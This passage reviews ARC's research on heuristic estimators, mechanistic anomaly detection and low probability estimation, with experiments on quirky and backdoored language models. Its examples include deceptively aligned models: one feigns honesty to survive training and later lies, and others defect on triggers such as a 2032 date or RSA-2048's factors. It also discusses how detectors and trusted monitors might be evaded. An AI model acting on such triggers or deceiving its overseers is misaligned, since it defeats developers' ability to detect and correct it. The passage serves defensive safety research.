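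The average of $ab$ is therefore $\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac18$. Since $a$ OR $b$ equals $a+b-ab$, the estimate is $\tfrac14+\tfrac14-\tfrac18=\tfrac38$, which is exact.

### Cumulants

Covariances describe pairs of values, but some relationships only show up among three or more. For example, if $x$ and $y are random bits and $z$ is their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, then any two of the three bits are independent and all the covariances are 0. Someone who knows only the means and covariances would estimate the average of $xyz$ as $\tfrac18$. The true average is 0, because $z$ is 0 whenever $x$ and $y$ are both 1.

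Cumulants extend covariance to larger groups. The cumulant $\kappa(X_1,\dots,X_n)$ is the part of the relationship that involves all $n$ variables at once. The definition requires the average of any product to equal a sum over all the ways of dividing its factors into groups:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2\cdots X_n]=\sum_{\text{partitions}}\ \prod_{\text{groups}}\kappa(\text{group}).$$

For one variable the cumulant is the mean, and for two it is the covariance. For three, with $\mu$ for a mean and $\sigma$ for a covariance, the equation gives

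$$\kappa(X,Y,Z)=\mathbb{E}[XYZ]-\mu_X\mu_Y\mu_Z-\sigma_{XY}\,\mu_Z-\sigma_{XZ}\,\mu_Y-\sigma_{YZ}\,\mu_X.$$

For the XOR example this is $0-\tfrac18=-\tfrac18$, which equals the error in the estimate. Independent variables have a joint cumulant of 0, so Christiano and colleagues generalize the presumption of independence by setting every unknown cumulant to 0 until they have an argument for a different value.

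Cumulant propagation applies this to circuits that add and multiply real numbers, with independent Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs. Addition is easy, because the cumulants of a sum are sums of cumulants. For a product $XY$ and any other group of variables $S$, the rule is

$$\kappa(XY,S)=\kappa(X,Y,S)+\sum_{S=S_1\cup S_2}\kappa(X,S_1)\,\kappa(Y,S_2),$$

where the sum runs over all the ways of splitting $S$ into two parts. The covariance rule above is the case where $S$ contains only $Z$ and the three-way cumulant is 0.

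The drawback is the amount of computation required. A circuit with $m$ gates has roughly $m^2$ covariances and $m^r$ cumulants of order $r$, so a circuit with a million gates has more than $10^{17}$ cumulants of order 3. The estimator therefore takes as input a list of cumulants to track, called an "argument", and treats the rest as 0. Its running time grows roughly as the square of the list's length. To combine two arguments, the estimator merges the lists.

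The paper says that tracking more cumulants improved the estimates in practice, but it reports no experiments. The researchers could not prove in any general sense that the method beats guessing, since it is easy to construct circuits on which it does worse. ARC later returned to cumulant propagation for wide networks with random weights.

### Squares with a negative average

Cumulant propagation has every property on the list except respect for proofs. For example, a one-line proof shows that the square of a real number is never negative, but the method can give a negative estimate for the average of a square.

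Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that $X$ and $Y$ have covariance 0.9, as do $Y$ and $Z$. Nobody has tracked the covariance of $X$ and $Z$, so the method takes it to be 0. It then estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-2Y+Z)^2]=1+4+1-3.6-3.6+0=-1.2.$$

If $X$ and $Z$ both follow $Y$ closely, they must also be related to each other. A better default would be $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, the maximum-entropy guess, which assumes the least beyond what is already known. With this default, the estimate becomes 0.42.

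For covariances, an estimator can avoid the problem by tracking every pair or by computing this maximum-entropy guess, though this takes polynomially more time. Higher cumulants are harder. If a variable $X$ has mean 0, variance 1, fourth cumulant 100, and third and fifth cumulants 0, and the sixth is untracked, cumulant propagation estimates the average of $(100X-X^3)^2$ as less than −8,000, even though the average of a square can't be negative. Maximum entropy doesn't provide a default here, because adding a tiny chance of an enormous value barely changes the entropy but can make the sixth cumulant arbitrarily large.

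Christiano and colleagues reject replacing every negative estimate of a square with 0, because this discards everything learned from the calculation and, at least in its simple version, breaks linearity. The estimation method can also produce impossible values for the Boolean circuits, returning "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

### Choosing which arguments to present

A correct heuristic argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each 1 or −1, and the estimator has no information about them, so it estimates their sum as 0. Someone proves that $A=1$, and the estimate rises to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the estimate is now further from it.

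Someone who picks the arguments can exploit this on a large scale. For example, a million values of 1 or −1 with no visible pattern will typically sum to within a couple of thousand of 0. But a person who computes the values and gives the estimator only the 1s can push its estimate to about 500,000 without giving it any false information. If an infinite sequence of such values has weights $1/x^s$, with $s$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1, the full sum almost certainly converges, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity. Someone who reveals only positive or only negative terms can therefore drive the estimate as high or as low as they like, however many terms the estimator has already been given.

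A debate between two advocates does not solve the problem. Suppose each value in a sum is 2 with probability one third and −1 with probability two thirds, for an average of 0, and the two sides take turns revealing one value each. The side arguing for a high total reveals 2s and the other side reveals −1s, so each pair of turns raises the estimate by 1, and it goes to infinity. Proving bounds on the answer doesn't solve the problem either. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that lies between −1 and 1 by definition, but an advocate can keep moving its estimate from one end of that range to the other forever.

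They respond that the estimates are still reasonable when nobody has selected the arguments to mislead, and that when somebody has, a careful reasoner should take the selection into account. If an advocate searched hard for evidence of a high value and found very little, that suggests the value is low. But this reasoning needs information about where the arguments came from, which their estimator doesn't receive.

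The second is that the problem seems to be confined to badly behaved quantities like these sums. The authors hope that estimates of more ordinary quantities converge quickly, but they have not proved it. They accept that if cherry-picking could stop estimates of arbitrary quantities from converging, their test would be impossible to pass and the whole project would be in doubt. ARC has particular reason to worry because it expects to use a search program to find the arguments about a neural network. If the search rewards arguments for pushing an estimate in one direction, the program will cherry-pick like the one-sided advocate.

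### The matrix completion prizes

In 2023 ARC held a public contest on matrix completion, a part of the missing-covariance problem that involves filling in the blanks in a partly known table of numbers. In the example with $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, the covariance table has a blank for $X$ and $Z$. Entering 0 produces a table that no variables could have, while entering 0.81 produces a possible one.

The same problem arises in a single linear step of a network. If the inputs are independent with variance 1 and the step multiplies them by a matrix $A$, the covariances of the outputs are the entries of $AA^{\top}$. A combination of the outputs with weights $v$ has variance

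$$v^{\top}AA^{\top}v=|A^{\top}v|^2,$$

which cannot be negative. With $m$ inputs and $m$ outputs, computing all of $AA^{\top}$ takes a full matrix multiplication. Computing only about $m$ of its entries is faster but leaves most of the table blank.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* works through a case with five outputs of variance 1, in which neighbours have covariance 0.9 and the other covariances are unknown. Setting the unknown covariances to zero gives $y_1-y_2+y_3-y_4+y_5$ a variance of −2.2, which is impossible. If outputs $k$ places apart instead have covariance $0.9^k$, the variance is about 1. The authors knew a fast way to make such estimates when the known covariances form a chain or a tree, but not for other patterns.

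According to the Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results*, ARC hoped in early 2023 to find an estimator for $v^{\top}AA^{\top}v$ that would work for any matrix and any argument. It offered a prize for two matrix completion problems. ARC received several submissions it considered useful but no complete solution, and it closed the contest after giving some awards. It described the contest as part of a year spent looking for algorithms and for evidence that the problems are hard, and working out which properties of an estimator its alignment plans really need.

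In January 2024, Angell published *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, which gives solutions whose running time depends polynomially on the precision. Each extra decimal place of accuracy can therefore multiply the running time by a fixed factor, whereas with a logarithmic dependence it would only add a fixed amount.

### Errors that nobody can predict

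ARC also looked for better axioms. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) starts from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict.

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. With no information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and averages 4.5, so the estimate is $20\times4.5=90$. A proof that the digit for $\sqrt{101}$ is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Proofs of all twenty digits bring it to the true value of 78. Before seeing any particular proof, the estimator should have no reason to expect the estimate to go up or down. Formally, if $\Pi'$ is part of a larger set of arguments $\Pi$, then

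$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)\,\big|\,\Pi'\big)=\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi').$$

The paper calls this property iterated estimation, after the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. A stronger version also requires the error to be uncorrelated with any other estimate that the same arguments support.

The equation is hard to use. An estimator could satisfy it by recognizing expressions that match its left-hand side and copying out the right-hand side, without reasoning any better about anything else. The equation also constrains how $\mathbb{G}$ handles expressions that contain its own code, which gives little guidance to someone still writing that code.

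The paper therefore tries an external standard called accuracy. Choose a distribution $D$ of expressions $Y$, an estimator $f$, and a predictor $X$, which is some clue that is easy to compute. The estimator is $X$-accurate if

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim D}\big[(Y-f(Y))\,X\big]=0.$$

When $X=1$, this means that the errors average out to zero. Suppose $Y=2c_1+3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The estimator $f=3c_2$ has an average error of zero, but it isn't $c_1$-accurate, because its error is $2c_1$ and the average of $2c_1\times c_1$ is 2. Anyone who knows $c_1$ could improve the estimate. In general, $f$ is $X$-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of $X$ to it cannot reduce its expected squared error.

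This suggests combining arguments by linear regression. If two arguments give estimates $X_1$ and $X_2$, regression finds the weighted sum $\beta_1X_1+\beta_2X_2$ with the smallest expected squared error, and that sum is accurate with respect to both. But computing the weights requires the average of $X_1X_2$ over the distribution.

Christiano and colleagues show that even this can be out of reach. They consider the average product of $n$ jointly normal variables with mean 0, which is a sum over all the ways of pairing the variables up. For four variables it is

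$$\mathbb{E}[Z_1Z_2Z_3Z_4]=\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34}+\sigma_{13}\sigma_{24}+\sigma_{14}\sigma_{23},$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of $Z_i$ and $Z_j$. For twenty variables there are 654,729,075 terms. An argument in this setting computes some well-organized part of the sum. When the covariances are themselves independent standard normal draws, the average of $X_1X_2$ equals the number of pairings that appear in both parts.

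Counting those shared pairings is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The proof uses two partial sums built from a formula. The pairings in one represent the possible true-or-false assignments to the formula's variables, and those in the other represent the ways of satisfying its clauses. The pairings that appear in both sums correspond to the assignments that make the formula true.

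The theorem rules out an efficient way to compute the weighted sum exactly, assuming that #P-hard problems have no fast algorithms. It does not rule out a cleverer way of merging the arguments, though the authors conjecture that there isn't one. They also give an algorithm that estimates the overlap by sampling and merges the arguments approximately, but its running time can be exponential when two large partial sums are almost identical. They leave the general case open.

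In their other case study the merge is easy to compute but gives bad answers. The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all the products one can form by taking one entry from each row and each column. For a two-by-two matrix it is $A_{11}A_{22}+A_{12}A_{21}$. Choosing an entry from each row independently, and ignoring the rule about columns, gives a "row estimate". There is a similar column estimate, and an estimate based only on the total of all the entries. For two-by-two matrices with standard normal entries, the paper's regression formula combines them as

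$$E_{\text{row}}+E_{\text{col}}-E_{\text{total}}+\tfrac12.$$

The merged estimate can be negative even when every entry of the matrix is positive. The 2×2 matrix with 3 in the top left corner and 0.1 everywhere else has permanent $0.3+0.01=0.31$. The row and column estimates are both exact, at $\tfrac12\times3.1\times0.2=0.31$, but the estimate from the total is $\tfrac18\times3.3^2$, or about 1.36. The merged estimate is therefore about −0.24. An accurate merge can still give an absurd answer for a particular matrix, because accuracy only constrains averages over the whole distribution.

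A more natural merge multiplies and divides estimates, which keeps the result positive for positive matrices, but it fails the accuracy conditions. Christiano and colleagues concluded from the two case studies that accuracy was unlikely to be the right standard. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on the paper leaves open how to formalize the principle of unpredictable errors.

By October 2024 ARC had a clearer list of requirements for a general estimator, but no estimator that met them and no formal language covering the arguments mathematicians use. The 2024 paper ends by suggesting a different view of heuristic arguments for neural networks, as models of how the values inside a network are distributed. In 2025 ARC took up the narrower goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as sampling does.

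## What explanations are for, anomaly detection and rare-failure estimates (2022–2024)

ARC wanted a formal definition of explanation so that an algorithm could use explanations. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) would use them to detect when a model's usual behaviour arises for an unusual reason. Low probability estimation (LPE) would use them to estimate how often a model fails when the failures are too rare to turn up in tests. ARC described MAD in late 2022 and published its first experiments on LPE in October 2024. Both times, it lacked the general estimator that its plans call for.

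### Explaining why the diamond stays on camera

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the example of the diamond in the vault. On a training set with no sensor tampering, a predictor often predicts that the diamond will stay on camera. This pattern is very specific because millions of pixels have to form a diamond, several cameras have to show it from consistent angles, and it has to look the same from one frame to the next. ARC wants to explain the pattern using only the weights and the inputs, which determine the predictions however the weights came about. That rules out explaining it by saying that training rewarded the predictor for matching reality.

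Suppose the predictor simulates physics. The explanation $\pi$ might be that the cameras pick up light reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change, so the image doesn't change either. Now a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image still doesn't change, but the atoms do, so $\pi$ no longer applies. It also fails if the robber tampers with a camera, because the camera then no longer picks up light from those atoms. $\pi$ doesn't apply even if the replica is perfect down to the last atom. Atoms normally stay put because the forces between them withstand small disturbances, whereas a swap is an enormous disturbance engineered to leave everything looking the same.

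ARC suspected that nobody could steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera "for the normal reason". If some action did achieve this, ARC thought it might be reasonable to define that action as not stealing the diamond.

In general, let $f(x)$ measure some property of a model's output, such as whether it predicts a safe diamond, and let $D$ be the trusted data. Given a new input $x^*$, MAD asks how much of the difference

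$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]$$

comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on $D$. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. MAD looks for strange processing, which a perfectly ordinary input might set off and a strange input might not.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the distinction with a circuit that takes three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs 1 if $\max(a,b)=\max(b,c)$. This happens when $b$ is at least as large as both $a$ and $c$, and also when $a=c$. For large random numbers, the first condition holds about a third of the time and the second almost never. A proof that covers only the first condition therefore explains nearly all the 1s. The circuit also outputs 1 on the input (7, 2, 7), but the proof doesn't apply there.

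ARC hoped that the same test would expose deceptive alignment. Its example is a model that wants to maximize paperclips and predicts videos accurately in training because it has concluded that its survival depends on doing so. During training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it later lies to help a robot rebellion, its answers change because its strategy has changed. A detector that could separate these causes would flag the lie, and the developers could shut the model down and retrain it on that input. This would not help if that one action were already catastrophic, or if shutting the model down caused a catastrophe.

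### Scoring a new input

A real model probably has many reasons for predicting a safe diamond, and nobody can label them as good or bad. ARC proposed to get around this with a worst-case rule. Suppose there are $N$ separate reasons, which occur on the trusted data with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$. The developers choose the data carefully enough to be confident that all the bad reasons together account for at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cases. Any set of reasons $S$ with

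$$\sum_{k\in S}p_k\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k$$

might then be the complete set of good ones. The algorithm finds the set of this kind that explains the new prediction least well, and flags the input if that set leaves the prediction unexplained.

For example, suppose three reasons account for 70, 29.9 and 0.1 per cent of the cases, and $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent. Every set that meets the condition must contain both common reasons, so a prediction that arises from either of them passes. The two common reasons meet the condition without the rare one, so a prediction that arises from the rare reason is flagged.

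The rule is cautious, and a harmless but rare reason also triggers it. In ARC's extreme case, a billion equally common reasons are all good and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, so the algorithm can't distinguish any one of them from tampering. ARC considered this manageable because developers could use cleaner data to justify a smaller $\varepsilon$. For real models, ARC planned to replace the list of reasons with the parts of a heuristic explanation. This works only if the algorithm has to keep or drop whole mechanisms. If it could drop individual cases, it could always leave the new input unexplained.

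ARC also needed the good and bad cases to be distinguishable with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines whether this is possible. If no efficient algorithm can tell a safe diamond from a well-faked one, developers couldn't train a truthful reporter even with perfect labels. ARC had neither a strong argument that such an algorithm always exists nor a convincing counterexample.

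### A good defence is also unusual

ARC admitted a more serious problem in its original proposal. If the training data contains no attempted thefts, the diamond is normally safe because nobody tried to steal it. When the AI later stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, so the algorithm may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering.

The proposed fix adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. On the trusted data, the plate and the camera agree because both readings depend on the diamond being there. The algorithm now searches for explanations that account for almost all of this agreement on the trusted data and for each reading separately on the new input. Of these, it picks the one that accounts for the least of the agreement on the new input.

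If the AI defended the diamond, the explanation has to include the defence, because otherwise it can't account for either reading. It also has to include the link from a safe diamond to agreeing sensors, because that link is needed to explain the trusted data. Together these explain why the sensors agree, so the algorithm doesn't flag the input. If a robber tampered with both sensors, the explanation can include the tampering's effect on the camera and its effect on the plate, but leave out that the same tampering makes them agree. The agreement is then unexplained, so the algorithm flags the input. ARC thought this approach might work for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but set it aside until more was known about what explanations would look like.

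David Matolcsi, who worked as a theorist at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, later wrote three posts about the agenda's difficulties. The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends them for understanding the objections. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can correctly separate harmless anomalies from harmful ones. In one of his examples, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots for the diamond and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, although the trusted data contained no nanobots. He doubted that an algorithm would count this as the usual explanation and still count tampering as a different one. His colleagues agreed that such false alarms would occur but expected them only in outlandish situations. Matolcsi feared that a new type of drill might be enough to trigger one. He noted that neither side could settle the question because nobody had an algorithm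 to examine.

By then ARC had another idea for telling the cases apart, based on what happens if someone deletes part of the AI's plan. Half a defence may let the robber get away with the diamond, in which case all the cameras show an empty vault. Half a tampering plan may fix one camera and forget the other, so the cameras contradict each other. A predictor that could work out the result of partial plans might therefore reveal tampering. Matolcsi thought the idea clever but saw several gaps in it:

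- A plan with 50 steps has about $10^{15}$ possible subsets, though he expected that an efficient search might get around this.
- An AI might hire people to do the tampering, and half of the plan to hire them might produce no contradiction at all.
- If a robber is attacking the cameras and the AI defends them, deleting half of the defence leaves some cameras exposed. The pictures then contradict each other although the AI behaved well. ARC acknowledged this problem and had no solution.

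He also thought the method had little to do with heuristic explanations, since deleting parts of a plan or adding noise to a model's internal values requires no theory of explanation. He considered such experiments promising in their own right.

For deceptive alignment, the dispute is over how finely an explanation should separate a model's reasons for acting. In ARC's paperclip example, the decision to be honest is part of the normal mechanism, so a lie departs from it. Matolcsi replies that a scheming model always does whatever helps it to gain power, so betraying its developers arguably follows the same mechanism. An explanation that broad would miss the betrayal, but a narrower one would produce more false alarms. In the comments on Matolcsi's first post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a member of ARC's staff listed false positives in MAD among the objections they found most troubling,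 but added that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them.

### Detectors for quirky language models

ARC had encouraged others to try mechanistic anomaly detection on existing models without waiting for the theory. In an interview with Mark Xu, Filan (2023) described the aim as detecting bad behaviour without knowing in advance exactly what it looks like. To test a detector, researchers need a model known to produce outputs in more than one way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests using models with hidden backdoors, as well as some more natural cases. For instance, a character in a story may give a wrong answer because the language model doesn't know the right one, or because the model represents the character as ignorant.

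*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models that answer questions correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob. The detector sees only Alice's easy questions. Small classifiers called probes read the model's internal values at each layer, and the detector joins their outputs into a vector $x$. It then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these vectors on the trusted examples. Its score for a new example is the Mahalanobis distance

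$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

which measures how far the example lies from the mean, relative to how much the trusted examples usually vary in that direction. The test is whether Bob's hard questions score higher than Alice's hard questions.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors could succeed at this by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. Two of the three work at EleutherAI, which researches language models. They replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names and kept the test names out of the trusted data. On every dataset but one, this made anomalies harder to detect, or no easier.

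They then fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on topics such as arithmetic, populations and sentiment, and tried many kinds of detectors. They scored these by AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous example scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. No detector worked for every model and task. The best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral but only 0.79 on Llama. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, every average was below 0.8 and many were close to chance.

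These figures come from detectors that could also study unlabelled test data, including the anomalies, before scoring it. This is like a developer collecting examples of misbehaviour and gradually getting better at catching it. ARC is most worried about a model that acts against its developers just once, which a detector would have to catch the first time. Johnston and colleagues also tested that setting and found somewhat lower scores on average.

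The best detector on Mistral also did well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, scoring 0.93. MAD requires this ability because a detector should flag a different mechanism even when the output looks fine. However, the detector may have responded to whatever distinguishes Bob-like names from Alice-like ones, rather than to the faulty rule.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) looks at how the model's loss changes instead of comparing internal values. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records the loss on some trusted examples and on the new input, using the model's original answer in place of a correct label. If the losses rise and fall together, the new input and the trusted examples probably depend on the same parts of the model. The detector flags the new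 input if its loss doesn't follow theirs.

The paper explains why this should catch a hidden mechanism. Ordinary tests would probably reveal a mechanism that disturbed normal behaviour, so a hidden one has to depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect the loss on trusted examples. The two losses therefore move separately.

On a standard set of image-model backdoors, their detector averaged 0.93 for defence effectiveness, against 0.83 for the next best. On language models with several types of backdoor, its AUROC was consistently above 0.98. It still worked on models whose makers had disguised their internal values to fool other detectors. These results are much stronger than those on quirky models, but the tests are different. In ARC's hardest version of the backdoor task, the attacker sees the detector before choosing how to insert the backdoor, which doesn't happen in a benchmark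 of existing attacks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also report early evidence that the method detects images unlike the trusted ones. This may be useful, but Matolcsi's false alarms would arise in the same way.

None of these detectors contains an explanation of the model's normal behavior. They compare statistics, which doesn't show whether a difference matters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that MAD mainly needs better ways of breaking a network into its mechanisms. Current methods find which features are active on an input, but not the mechanisms in the weights that process those features.

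ARC has not supplied the missing theory either. Christiano and colleagues gave a semi-formal definition in 2024, calling an input a mechanistic anomaly if the model gets a low loss on it for a "different reason" than it does on average. In June 2026, Michael Winer wrote in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned the hope behind MAD into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He could not begin to say how it would work, and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues remained optimistic, but ARC had put most work on MAD aside until it understood why models get a low loss. *MAD Agenda*, an undated post from outside ARC, proposes to state conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

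### Estimating failures that no test finds

LPE is easier to state because it needs only a distribution of inputs, a model and a precise definition of catastrophe. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions, an explanation could avoid a huge amount of sampling, even if the estimate has to be fairly accurate.

Seeing each condition once, in about three million runs in total, gives only a rough estimate. If an event turns up $k$ times in a sample, the estimate of its probability has a typical relative error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. With 100 million runs for each condition, each turns up about 100 times, so each estimate has an error of about 10 per cent. The product of the three estimates then has an error of about $\sqrt3\times10$, or 17 per cent. Direct sampling would need more than $3\times10^{19}$ runs to be as accurate.

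*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the misbehaviour in a test, developers would have to fake convincing news from 2032, and the model might detect the fake because it named the wrong president. They could instead write template articles and fill in names and details at random, but perhaps only one combination in a trillion would convince the model. No test would find that combination, but an estimator might detect that three neurons respond to three of the details and that the model misbehaves when all three are active. Training the model to lower the estimated probability of misbehaviour would then remove the behaviour, even though nobody had ever observed it.

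Adversarial training requires an actual input on which the model fails, whereas LPE would require only a distribution that contains one. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently find an input whose output starts with a long row of zeros. If a model failed only on such inputs, no red team would find one. Developers can still describe the distribution of all such inputs, and Hilton suggests that an estimator might be able to work with that description.

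### The experiments with small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The transformers they tested had one, two or four layers and roughly a million parameters. Wu and Hilton drew each input token (a word or part of a word) independently. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's top choice for the next token was a particular one chosen beforehand, such as "tree".

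They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each method to about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, so that sampling would usually never produce the target token. They ran the small models on the order of a billion times to learn the true probabilities.

The strongest methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. If $D$ is the real distribution, $D'$ is one that favours the event, and $1(x)$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, then

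$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{event}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\!\left[1(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{D'(x)}\right].$$

For example, suppose the model outputs "tree" exactly when the input contains "leaf", which happens once in a thousand inputs. If half the inputs drawn from $D'$ contain "leaf", half of them produce "tree", but each success counts for only $0.001/0.5=0.002$, so the average is the correct 0.001. The method becomes unreliable if "branch" also triggers "tree" and $D'$ almost never includes it. The estimate is then too low in most runs and far too high in the few where "branch" appears, because the correction gives those inputs an enormous weight.

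Wu and Hilton looked for tokens that made the target more likely by using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. One method raised the probability of those tokens at each position separately. The other started from a random input and changed it step by step, favouring changes that seemed to bring it closer to producing the target.

ARC's own approach was activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and uses it to estimate the rare probability. Wu and Hilton first tried a Gaussian, but its tails did not match the real ones. They then developed quadratic logit decomposition, which runs the model on $n$ inputs and rescales the values in the last hidden layer so that they are uncorrelated. It then splits each result into a part $a$ along a single direction that matters for the target token and a remainder $b$. If $a$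 and $b$ are independent, any $a$ could have occurred with any $b$, so $n$ real examples yield $n^2$ artificial ones, or ten billion from 100,000 runs.

For a given $b$, the target token wins only if $a$ lies in a certain range. After sorting the values of $a$, a program can quickly count those in that range without checking each one.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates by the Itakura–Saito loss,

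$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1,$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the estimate. It is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two. An estimate that is ten times too low gets a loss of 6.7, and one that is ten times too high gets 1.4.

Both importance-sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat naive sampling and the Gaussian fit, though results varied widely between input distributions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) likewise said that its method had outperformed naive sampling but not the methods that search for inputs. Matolcsi called the paper a negative result for ARC's ideas, though not a conclusive one, since these were the first experiments.

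The comparison is weak evidence about whether understanding a network's structure can produce better estimates, because none of the methods used much of that structure. Quadratic logit decomposition uses only the last hidden layer, and importance sampling also uses gradients that depend on the model's weights. ARC's theoretical argument for its approach is that a search for inputs must fail on something like the hash function, but the experiments included no such case.

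*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same task over the same range of probabilities. It points out that rescaling makes $a$ and $b$ uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, so combining them freely can bias the estimate. Quadratic logit decomposition has no way to incorporate an argument that would correct this bias. ARC itself returned to networks simpler than a one-layer transformer and looked for estimates it could analyse mathematically.

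### How small a probability can be useful

Matolcsi was more pessimistic about low probability estimation than about mechanistic anomaly detection. He described a hypothetical model that becomes dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, all three at once. Each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three occurring together would be $(2/10{,}000)^3$, or $8\times10^{-12}$, but people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too. This correlation exists in the world, but the model need not represent it. ARC held that an estimate needs to reflect only what the model has somehow learned. Matolcsi considered that reasonable, but thought it would make the estimates useless for predicting ordinary misbehaviour, since a model usually has no information about how often users will provoke it.

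Developers could still train a model to lower the estimate, whether or not it is accurate. But a scheming model can choose a signal so unlikely that its estimated probability is too small to distinguish from noise. In an example from Christiano, the model waits until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody can yet factorize. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, so the model will recognize them once computers are powerful enough to find them. A random guess has less than a $10^{-300}$ chance of being right, so even a perfect estimator would return a number too small for training against it to have any effect.

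Hilton's suggestion of describing a distribution without sampling from it might help here, since "prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048" is such a description. But developers would have to think of that signal. Matolcsi wrote that ARC expected to need a more sophisticated version of LPE for such cases and had not proposed one.

Matolcsi also doubted that anyone can estimate such probabilities for a large model. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least a hundred words that end in "I want to kill you". Countless strange routes lead to that ending, and he saw no way to add them up. ARC again gave its usual answer, that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. He replied that if this refers to a probability that a scheming model uses in its plans, then extracting it is the original problem of eliciting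 latent knowledge, and a method for estimating rare outputs would not help.

The ARC staff member who replied to the first post agreed that small estimates getting lost in the noise was a major concern. They justified the research by an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that ARC could convincingly apply to neural networks. They expected this framework to be useful for something even if the plans for MAD and LPE changed. In this view, the two applications are mainly evidence that good explanations would be useful.

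### Relying on a slow but trusted detector

LPE requires someone to define a catastrophe, and MAD requires someone to define an anomaly. ARC often assumed that a trusted but slow model $T$ could do both. If $T$ reasons for long enough about an action that a stronger, untrusted model $U$ proposes, it can reliably decide whether the action is catastrophic. But $T$ is too slow to run on every action. If it were fast enough, developers would use it to block the catastrophic ones and wouldn't need explanations.

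In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi says most of ARC's theoretical work in his last half-year there depended on this assumption. ARC thought developers might build such a detector, but mostly hoped to solve the easier problem first and drop the assumption later. The detector was supposed to show which parts of $U$ need explaining. An algorithm would treat $U$ and the detector as one large network, look for an explanation of why it so rarely reports a catastrophe, and work backwards from the report to the relevant parts of $U$. It could then ignore the many facts about $U$ that have nothing to do with safety.

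For MAD, ARC called the corresponding problem safe distillation. $T$ and $U$ do the same task, and the goal is to detect when $U$'s answer differs from the one $T$ would have given, using no more time than $U$ takes. This leaves no doubt about what counts as an anomaly. Detecting these differences may also be possible, since a network that has learned to match $T$ might contain $T$'s answer even when it outputs another.

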